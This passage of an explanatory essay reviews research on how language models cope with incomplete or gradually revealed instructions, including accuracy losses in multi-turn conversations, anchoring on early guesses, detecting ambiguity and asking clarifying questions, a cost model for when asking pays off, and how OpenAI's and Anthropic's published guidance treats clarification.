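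The 95.1% was partly guaranteed, because Laban and colleagues discarded any instruction whose pieces, given together, scored below 80% of the original in preliminary runs. But this doesn't affect the comparison between one message and several, since both use the same pieces. They also applied the 80% rule to the pieces in shuffled order, so the order of the details probably matters less than whether they are split across messages.

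The scoring favoured the piecemeal conversations, because a model got credit for its best answer at any stage of a conversation but had only one attempt at a complete instruction (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, in the published version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*).

Of the two text tasks, the caption task is better evidence about late clarification. The user first sends a table, then marks the cells to describe, names the web page and section the table came from, and finally supplies ten sample captions. This is close to how people refine a request after seeing a draft. GPT-4.1's score on this task fell by nearly half. In the summary task, the first message contains the question and the required format, and later messages only add documents, two at a time. The drop in that task is evidence that models struggle to update a summary as new sources arrive, which is a different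 problem from handling late clarification.

### Good runs and bad runs

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. If S is the set of ten scores a model gets on one instruction, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S.

When the pieces of an instruction came one at a time, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction then differed by about 50 points.

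On tasks that a model either passes or fails, aptitude can stay high even when the model fails most of its runs. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it has the complete instruction, but in only six when the details arrive gradually. Its average falls from 100 to 60 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100, as it would with only two successes. The small drop in aptitude therefore means that models could usually still reach a good answer in their best runs.

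Making sampling less random didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 0, a model picks its most probable next word each time. This cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 with complete instructions. In piecemeal conversations, unreliability was still 29.7 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Tiny numerical differences can still change a word, and a changed word early on can alter the rest of the conversation.

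Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into one to eight messages and found that two messages were enough to make models less reliable. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of messages makes little difference once there are at least two, which fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o. All 31 instructions were unusually detailed, so splitting a simple request over two messages may do less harm.

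### Early guesses that stick

Laban and colleagues suggest that models guess the missing details, write a full answer too soon, and then build on that answer instead of reconsidering it.

Early answers are associated with worse results. In the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, because the models chose when to answer and may have waited more often on problems that suited them. In the other four tasks, they nearly always attempted an answer straight away. Early answers were also common in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which used a similar simulation in which the model could search documents. There, 44.2% of replies were attempts at an answer and 40.7% were requests for clarification.

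The evidence that wrong guesses lower the scores is less direct. On five of the six tasks, conversations with shorter replies scored higher, and Laban and colleagues suspect that long replies contain more guesses. In one conversation about the calories in pastries, Llama-3.1-8B began by describing four pastries unrelated to the question. It kept updating them as real details arrived, and eventually gave the calories for only one of the products the user had asked about. The two reasoning models in the test wrote longer replies, and their scores fell about as much as the other models' did.

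Several signs suggest that models hold on to earlier answers. Their answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions. Even the correct Python functions were 27% longer. In the summary task, models often exceeded a 300-word limit that they mostly kept to when everything came in one message. They also cited the documents unevenly. In the eighth version of a summary, 20% of citations were to documents from the latest message, compared with 8% for those from the second or third.

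Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten German sentences about as well when they received them two at a time as when they received them all at once. Each new pair adds to the translation without changing the earlier sentences, so an earlier answer does no harm.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, see the early guess as a reasonable result of training models to be helpful. They think the problem arises when a user adds a detail without objecting to the guess and the model treats this as approval.

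That could change the result in the secretary's case. She receives an overview and then writes "Include the deadline for each action". Before, that sentence gave the decisions a weight of 0.79. Suppose the model also treats her lack of complaint as evidence that she wanted an overview, which multiplies the overview's weight by five. The products are then 0.06 × 5 = 0.30 for the overview, 0.27 for the decisions and 0.01 for the notice for parents. The overview's weight becomes 0.30 / 0.58 = 0.52, so it remains the default, and the secretary gets the same overview with some deadlines added.

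If dissatisfied users usually complained, a user's silence would be evidence that they were satisfied. The simulated user almost never complained, because it was prompted to be lazy and provide only minimal information. Real users who object to a wrong guess might therefore get better results than the test suggests. Laban and colleagues expect worse results with real users, because people also misunderstand things, change direction and sometimes never supply a missing detail.

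Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't close the gap because the missing information isn't in the conversation, but that is true only at the start. By the last message, the model has every detail, and the same details are enough when they arrive in one message.

### Restating and starting again

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating information. In one, each message repeated everything the user had already said. In the other, the conversation ran as usual until a final message restated everything. The table shows average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

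| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One at a time, repeating everything in each message | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One at a time, restating everything at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating everything at the end recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repeating everything in each message recovered less, 31% for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

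These results are also the best evidence for anchoring. The final message contained essentially the same information as the single message, plus a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong, yet the models scored 14 to 18 points lower than with the single message. The main remaining difference was the earlier conversation, although the simulated user occasionally left out part of a piece.

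Starting a new conversation removes that earlier text. Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. If the consolidated instruction were as good as the full set of pieces, this would recover over 90% of the loss. They didn't test a model's own consolidation. It could leave out a detail or include one of the model's guesses, so the user should check it before pasting it.

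Warning the model that details might arrive gradually raised scores by only about 1%. Training works better. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains a model to wait until it has all the details, then answer as it would have if they had come in a single message. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in piecemeal conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%. The result supports the idea that answering too early causes some of the lost accuracy, though the training changed how the model wrote its final answer as well as when it gave it.

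### Have newer models closed the gap?

The gap has shrunk a little overall and a lot in programming. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team reran the six tasks in early 2026 and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later adapted 414 of the original instructions, covering every task except captions and summaries. Across eight models, some of them small and old, accuracy averaged 91.7% when the models received complete instructions and 55.4% when they received them one piece at a time. The table gives both percentages for three of the newer models.

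| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 96 → 93 | 97 → 88 | 98 → 95 |
| Maths problem | 95 → 77 | 95 → 65 | 98 → 56 |
| Database query | 94 → 43 | 94 → 42 | 93 → 36 |
| Tool commands | 87 → 41 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 38 |

These models lost 32%, 36% and 41% of their scores, averaged over the four tasks. The losses aren't directly comparable with those from 2025, because Chen and colleagues scored only the final reply, which is stricter than scoring the best answer at any stage. But the scoring alone can't explain such a large difference between programming and the other tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that recent progress in conversational coding may explain it.

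Some of the remaining loss seems easy to remove with training. Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, to answer at the end of a conversation as it would answer a complete instruction. Its accuracy on tool commands rose from 40% to 83%.

The effect is smaller when the user leaves less out of the first message. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), users gave at least one detail in the opening message and revealed more on two later occasions. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 96% on maths, from 80% to 76% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. It fell much further on web research, from 65% to 46%. A strong model can therefore handle a few late details in many tasks, but it still often goes wrong when it starts with only a vague aim.

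The evidence on newer models is thin for summaries and captions. The Decoder reports an average that includes these tasks, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Tack and colleagues tested them.

### When users change or misstate what they want

Users also change their minds, which leaves outdated requests in the conversation. In one of Chen and colleagues' problems, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, so the bill is $300. Partway through, the user suggests 2 bags and then writes "Ignore that revision". The correct answer is still $300. Across all the tasks, a rejected suggestion lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with the ordinary piecemeal conversation, and an accepted change lowered it by 5.5 points. Even two harmless questions about the same detail lowered it by 4.4 points.

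The damage accumulates with repeated rejections. In another test on four models, four rejected suggestions lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four messages asking harmless questions lowered it by 8.1. About 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. The automatic check covered explanations as well as answers, so some of those replies may have mentioned the content only to dismiss it.

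Putting everything in one complete message doesn't fully protect the user either, since accuracy was still 7.5 points lower with the suggestion and its rejection than without them. It is therefore better to leave out rejected ideas when merging a long conversation into a new instruction.

Tack and colleagues found that switching to a related task, such as from finding a restaurant to booking a table, lowered accuracy more than changing a detail. After two switches, GPT 5.5's accuracy on maths fell from 99% to 87.5%, while two changed details lowered it only to 97%. With two switches, two changes and two late details in the same conversation, it fell to 80.5%. Part of the problem is that models misidentify the current request. GPT 5.1 correctly stated what the user wanted 98% of the time after two late details, but 82% of the time after two switches. In conversations with switches, restating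 the current request in full at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved with a single message.

In these tests, the user always announces a change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, simulate users who may omit a requirement, give a wrong value or rely on a false assumption. The users may also change what they want without fully saying so, sometimes because the agent's own question has made them reconsider. Their patience is limited too:

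b_{t+1} = b_t − c(a_t),

where b_t is the patience left at step t and c(a_t) is the cost of the agent's action. A question uses up some patience and a rejected proposal uses up more. Once the agent can no longer afford either, it has to act on what it knows. Asking everything at the start is therefore risky, because the answers may be out of date by the time the agent uses them.

Zhang and colleagues found that better interaction consistently helped, but that agents still performed far worse than they could have with full knowledge of what the user wanted. Restating earlier messages can't help when the user changes what they want without saying so, because none of those messages contains the new request.

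## Can the model find out what is missing?

The school secretary can ask for deadlines only if she realises that her request left them out. If she doesn't, the model has to notice that the request is incomplete, work out what could be missing, and ask her before filling the gap itself. A model can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

### Noticing

Niwa and Iso asked four models whether each instruction in their dataset was ambiguous in its context, keywords, length, planning, style and theme. The right answer was "yes" for each kind of ambiguity that had an added sentence in the dataset. Each model answered once without examples and once with eight similar, labelled instructions in the prompt. The table gives percentages.

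| Model | Examples in the prompt | Gaps caught | Clear cases recognised | All six answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | none | 98.3 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| | eight | 14.0 | 86.8 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 99.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| | eight | 55.0 | 49.3 | 13.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | none | 96.6 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| | eight | 20.1 | 82.9 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 79.7 | 23.0 | 3.6 |
| | eight | 87.5 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

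Without examples, the models labelled nearly everything ambiguous. Adding examples raised the scores of every model except GPT-3.5, so Niwa and Iso conclude that examples are crucial for identifying ambiguity. But the examples seem to have changed how often the models answered "yes" more than their ability to tell ambiguous cases from clear ones. A program that answered "yes" at random 14% of the time would catch 14% of the ambiguous cases and recognise 86% of the clear ones, which is almost exactly what LLaMA-2 did with eight examples. The two percentages add up to 100 for any program that answers at random, and to between 98 and 104 in every row of the table.

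The best model got all six answers right for 23.2% of instructions. Roughly a quarter of the instructions have no added sentence, so a program that always answered "nothing is missing" would have done slightly better.

The labels partly explain the low scores. For example, an instruction that didn't mention style still counted as clear in style if no style sentence had passed the filters. Niwa and Iso had also found far more gaps by hand than the labels record. The models that flagged everything may therefore have been closer to a careful reader's view than their scores suggest. But they didn't indicate which gaps mattered, and a user wouldn't want to answer six questions about every request.

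Factual questions have more reliable labels. Su and Cardie used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which people had marked the ambiguous questions and listed their possible meanings. Asked whether each question was ambiguous, most of the ten models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones but did worse on the clear ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly identifying about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

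Su and Cardie then had the models answer the same questions, and used GPT-5-nano to classify the replies. Typically, more than 95% of a model's replies contained an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only for about 5% of ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages. Those passages also made models more likely to judge a question clear, although a passage can supply an answer without revealing what the user meant. For example, an article about the 1982 film of Annie can answer "Who played Annie?", but the user may mean the 1999 or 2014 film, which have different answers.

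The gap between judging and asking may be smaller in ordinary use. The prompt told the models to answer, so some of them may have been following instructions. The newest models tested were also only GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training that rewards immediate answers could also have contributed to the gap.

When the models correctly called a question ambiguous, they pointed to shared names more often than people did, and to scope much less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. A request for a summary leaves a similar choice open, so missing this kind of ambiguity may matter more for writing than one would expect from the models' overall accuracy.

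### Proposing

A model that knows the theme is missing still has to come up with plausible themes. Niwa and Iso told models which kind of information was missing, had each model write ten suggestions in separate attempts, and compared the best of the ten with the sentence in the dataset. GPT-3.5's best suggestion had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.544, compared with 0.363 for Mixtral and 0.183 for LLaMA-2. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the three scored 0.719, 0.615 and 0.487. When GPT-3.5 wrote all ten suggestions at once, they were more varied, but the best one's ROUGE-L score fell to 0.422.

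These scores probably overstate how well the models did. The suggestions used the same templates as the dataset, so some words matched automatically. "Answer with 20 to 30 words" and "Answer with 50 to 60 words" share four of their six words and score 0.67, though anyone who wanted the first would reject the second. GPT-3.5 also had an advantage because a fine-tuned version of it had written most of the dataset's sentences. The trial in which people chose from GPT-3.5's suggestions is better evidence that they were useful, since the chosen suggestions brought the final output closer to the reference text.

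Comparing suggestions with a reference sentence also sidesteps the question of what makes a clarification valid. Tang and colleagues propose a definition for questions with factual answers. Let W be the set of correct answers to a question under all its readings. For the question about who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book, W contains Sterling Holloway (1967 film) and Scarlett Johansson (2016 film). A rewritten question c is a valid clarification if it meets two conditions:

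- Uniqueness: c has exactly one correct answer, y_c.
- Faithfulness: y_c belongs to W.

"Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has a single answer but isn't faithful, because that answer isn't a correct response to the question about the snake. A third condition, answer equivalence, determines when two clarifications count as the same:

c ~ c′ if and only if y_c = y_c′.

Two differently worded questions about the snake in the 1967 film therefore count as one clarification. If every answer in W has at least one clarification, there is exactly one group of equivalent clarifications for each answer. This is because each group has a single answer (uniqueness), that answer is in W (faithfulness), and no two groups share an answer (equivalence). The number of readings of a question then equals the number of its correct answers. Readings that lead to the same answer count as one, which is sensible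 because the user gains nothing from choosing between them.

Tang and colleagues use this correspondence to estimate which answers a particular model knows. Their method, CircleClar, needs only the model's replies:

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers, and merge those that mean the same thing.
2. For each answer on the list, have the model rewrite the question so that this answer would be the correct one.
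3. Have the model answer the rewritten question several times.
4. Keep the answer if it is the most frequent reply and its share of the replies reaches a set threshold.

Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and, by mistake, Idris Elba, who voiced the tiger in the 2016 film. For Elba, it rewrites the question as "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?" and answers "Johansson" eight times out of ten, so Elba fails the check and drops off the list. But the method can't catch an error that the model makes consistently. If the model consistently answered "Elba" to the rewritten question, he would stay on the list.

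Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar with four models on three datasets, and it recovered the known answers best in seven of the 12 combinations. It helped smaller models most, because they listed more wrong answers for the check to remove. With GPT-5.5, it scored 49.3 out of 100 on the AmbigQA questions, while asking the model once for a list scored 46.9. On 96 ambiguous requests to search a database, the single list scored 52.0 and CircleClar 48.6. A strong model can therefore propose many of the alternatives without CircleClar, though both methods still missed or invented many.

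The number of answers that survive also determines what the model does next. It declines to answer if none survives, gives the answer if one does, and asks for clarification if more than one does. Overall, this rule led to the right action more often than the alternatives Tang and colleagues tried, including a prompt that described the rule and left the model to apply it.

The right action in this test depended on the model's knowledge rather than on what the user wanted. A model with knowledge of only the 2016 film was supposed to answer "Scarlett Johansson", even if the user meant the 1967 one. The rule also ignores how likely each reading is, so a model following it would ask about an alternative that hardly anyone means.

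The definition doesn't directly apply to summaries. No realistic instruction leaves only one acceptable summary of a governors' meeting, so "Include the deadline for each action" would fail the uniqueness condition. The instruction could pass if all the summaries that suit the secretary counted as one answer, but someone would have to decide which summaries those are.

### Asking

A model that notices information is missing still has to ask useful questions and recognise when it has learned enough. Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* by hiding the user's real task behind a vague request. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden.) In one case, the user wants a toy excavator for a child but begins with "I need something to keep him busy".

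A second language model, which knew the real task, played the user and revealed more in response to the assistant's questions. The conversation ended when the assistant started on the task or had used 15 turns. After each turn, the researchers had the assistant rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so that it couldn't use the list to decide what to ask. One candidate was the real task and the other 14 were similar, such as other products from the same Amazon search.

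The 14 models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. On average, their final rankings put the right task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional assignments and 32% for work on a computer's command line. Random guessing would give 7%. Individual models ranged from 8% to 54% for shopping, although all of them scored between 81% and 88% on the original shopping test, in which the request was clear.

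Dai and colleagues separated understanding the request from carrying it out because tests that score only the finished work can't distinguish the two. Their example is Ambig-SWE, a benchmark of underspecified software tasks. A coding agent that can ask questions may still fail one of these tasks because it misunderstood the request or because it wrote a bad program.

#### How people compare

People did better at finding the right product. In a separate study, 50 people each took the assistant's role once, and 48% ranked the right product first. The abstract compares this with the 22% to 32%, but the people had an easier version, with only five products and simulated users who began with more specific requests. On the same five products, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9% and the typical model about 25%.

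The 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance, since with so few sessions its standard error is about 9 points. The results also depended heavily on the product. GPT-5.4 found the right dog treats in every attempt, but never found the right antacid, wellington boots or travel mug. People found the dog treats and the antacid two thirds of the time, and the travel mug 18% of the time.

A follow-up test helps explain the people's advantage. Dai and colleagues showed the models the conversations that people had held with the simulated users. The typical model then ranked the right product first 49.5% of the time, about twice as often as with its own conversations. The models could evidently interpret the answers well enough, but people had drawn out more useful ones.

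#### Committing too early

One reason is that some models stop asking questions almost immediately. GPT-5.4 started on the task after an average of 1.2 to 2.4 turns, depending on the type of task. Gemini and Claude models took 3.7 to 5.9 turns, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took 6.4 to 8.5. Each model's timing was similar in all three settings, so it seems to depend more on the model than on the task.

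Longer conversations didn't guarantee success. Qwen3.5-9B ranked the right product first in 15.8% of shopping conversations, hardly more often than GPT-5.4 (12.9%), which asked far less. To see what the models gained from each conversation, Dai and colleagues had some of them assign a confidence to every candidate and measured how evenly they spread it:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i / log 15.

Here p_i is the share of the model's confidence given to candidate i. H is 1 if all 15 candidates seem equally likely and 0 if the model is certain of one. The fall in H over a conversation measures how much uncertainty the model resolved. This fall was close to zero for the GPT-5.4 models in shopping and up to 0.29 for the Qwen models.

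A fall in H means that the model has become more certain, but not necessarily more accurate. Before further training, Qwen3.5-9B was confident at the end of 64% of its shopping conversations, and both confident and wrong at the end of 53%. When it was confident, it was therefore wrong about five times out of six.

#### What further training gained

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to do better at shopping, using a reward of the form

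reward = 1.5 × r − 0.02 × T,

where T is the number of turns and r is 1 if the right product comes first in the final ranking, 0 if it comes last, and in proportion in between. The constants are the ones they used for evaluation, and those for training differed. With these constants, moving the right product up one place is worth 1.5/14, or 0.107. A question pays for itself if it has at least a one-in-five chance of doing that, so the formula favours asking.

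The table compares the original model with a version trained on example conversations and another trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The figures are percentages of conversations, except in the last row. "Confident" means more certain than in the median conversation.

| Outcome | Original | Trained on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right product ranked first | 15.2 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
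| Confident and wrong | 53.0 | 30.9 | 18.8 |
| Unsure and wrong | 32.0 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Average number of turns | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

Reinforcement learning improved the success rate by 8.4 points, but the model still failed more than three times in four. Its confidence changed more than its success rate. When the trained model was wrong, it was usually unsure, which could at least prompt it to ask again or warn the user. Neither version learned to resolve more uncertainty over a conversation. The average fall in H shrank from 0.29 to 0.15 with reinforcement learning and to 0.04 with examples. It is unknown whether larger models or other kinds of task would benefit similarly.

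All these results rely on simulated users, which may be a weakness. To check this, Dai and colleagues had real people play the user with three of the models. The models found the right product 40.9% of the time with real users and 42.0% with simulated ones. But the real users knew exactly which product they were meant to want, so the check doesn't cover users who start with only a vague idea, who were the subject of the main experiment.

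### When is a question worth asking?

Asking costs the user time, so a model that always asks would be tiresome even if its questions were good. Let p be the probability that the model's default reading is right, and L the cost to the user of getting the wrong one. Let c be the cost of answering a question, and q the probability that the model gets the reading right once it has the answer. The expected costs are

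guess: (1 − p) × L

ask: c + (1 − q) × L.

Asking is cheaper when

(q − p) × L > c.

Suppose the secretary has asked for a summary and the model's best guess is an overview, which is right for 60% of users. A question takes her a minute to answer and raises the chance of the right reading to 95%. If a wrong summary wastes ten minutes, guessing loses her 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes on average and asking loses her 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. If she could spot and correct the mistake in two minutes, guessing would lose her 0.8 minutes and asking 1.1, so the model should write the overview without asking. Asking saves time only if a wrong summary would waste more than about 2.9 minutes.

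The table adds two more cases with invented numbers. In the last one, the model will send its summary straight to parents, and a mistake would lead to two hours of phone calls.

| Situation | p | q | L (minutes) | Cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake costs ten minutes | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Mistake is easy to correct | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Default is usually right | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
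| Summary goes straight to parents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 120 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

Asking a question can be worthwhile even when the model is 95% sure, if a mistake would be serious enough. When an instruction has several gaps, the model can make the same calculation for each one and ask only the worthwhile questions. A model that asks only when its sampled outputs disagree doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so it can ask about an empty list and overlook a mistake that charges a customer twice.

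The model can also guess and state its assumption: "This covers the whole discussion. I can list only the decisions if you prefer." If the secretary takes 0.1 minutes to read that note, and it cuts the time lost to a wrong summary from ten minutes to three, the expected time lost is 0.1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.3 minutes, slightly less than with asking. This works well for a draft that nobody else has seen. It is less useful when an agent has already deleted a file, or in a long conversation, where models tend to build on their first answer even after the user corrects it.

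The calculation is only as accurate as the model's estimate of p. If the model estimates that 90% of users want an overview when only 60% do, it will guess, and users will lose an average of 4 minutes instead of 1.5. Qwen3.5-9B made this kind of mistake in most of its shopping conversations before further training. The drop in confident errors could therefore help users more than the 8.4-point rise in success, as long as the model acts on its uncertainty.

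Whether a model should ask a question also depends on whether anyone will answer it. In *AM-Bench*, nobody answered, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed the task. A model in a live chat can reasonably ask more questions than an agent that works overnight, though the agent could ask before its user leaves.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to the blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Guidelines in the Model Spec are weak defaults that the context can override. The October 2025 version includes the example of a user who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wanted the agent to ask when its actions would depend on assumptions about what the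 user meant. The request could mean sorting the files into folders or deleting some of them, and only the first is easy to undo.

OpenAI wants agents to fill in details that the user has left out, rather than ask about everything, while controlling the side effects of their actions (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). By the calculation above, an agent that can keep L small has less need to ask.

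The October 2026 revision relies more on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well where their instructions are silent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. By his account, a model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Covering all the meanings might give the secretary an overview followed by a list of decisions. The model would not have to ask a question, but the summary would be longer.

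The new Spec also limits how far a model should go in inferring what a user hasn't said. One passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it would replace the user's judgement with its own. For example, the model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of that regret as the user's decision. It should also use what it knows about the user from earlier conversations without overriding the details of the current request.

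In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic also generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and wants Claude to find the best action in situations that no rule anticipated. In one example, a business tells Claude to speak only in formal English, and a customer then asks for French. Claude has to work out whether the business cared about the language or only about the formality. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary, advises businesses to add "even if users request or talk in a different language" if they want English regardless. To add that instruction, a business has to foresee that a customer might ask for another language.

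It is harder to find out how far models follow this guidance. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models comply with the whole Model Spec, and the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. But the Spec also covers honesty, sensitive topics, style and much else, so a model could score that high without asking many useful questions.

Experiments on unclear requests measure more directly how often models ask questions. In Dai and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 usually began the task within two turns, even when the request was as vague as "something to keep him busy", though it might have asked more with its reasoning switched on. *AM-Bench* tested newer models and found that the same models asked far more often with one harness than with the other three. How often users get a question therefore depends partly on the harness, which guidance addressed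 to the model doesn't control.
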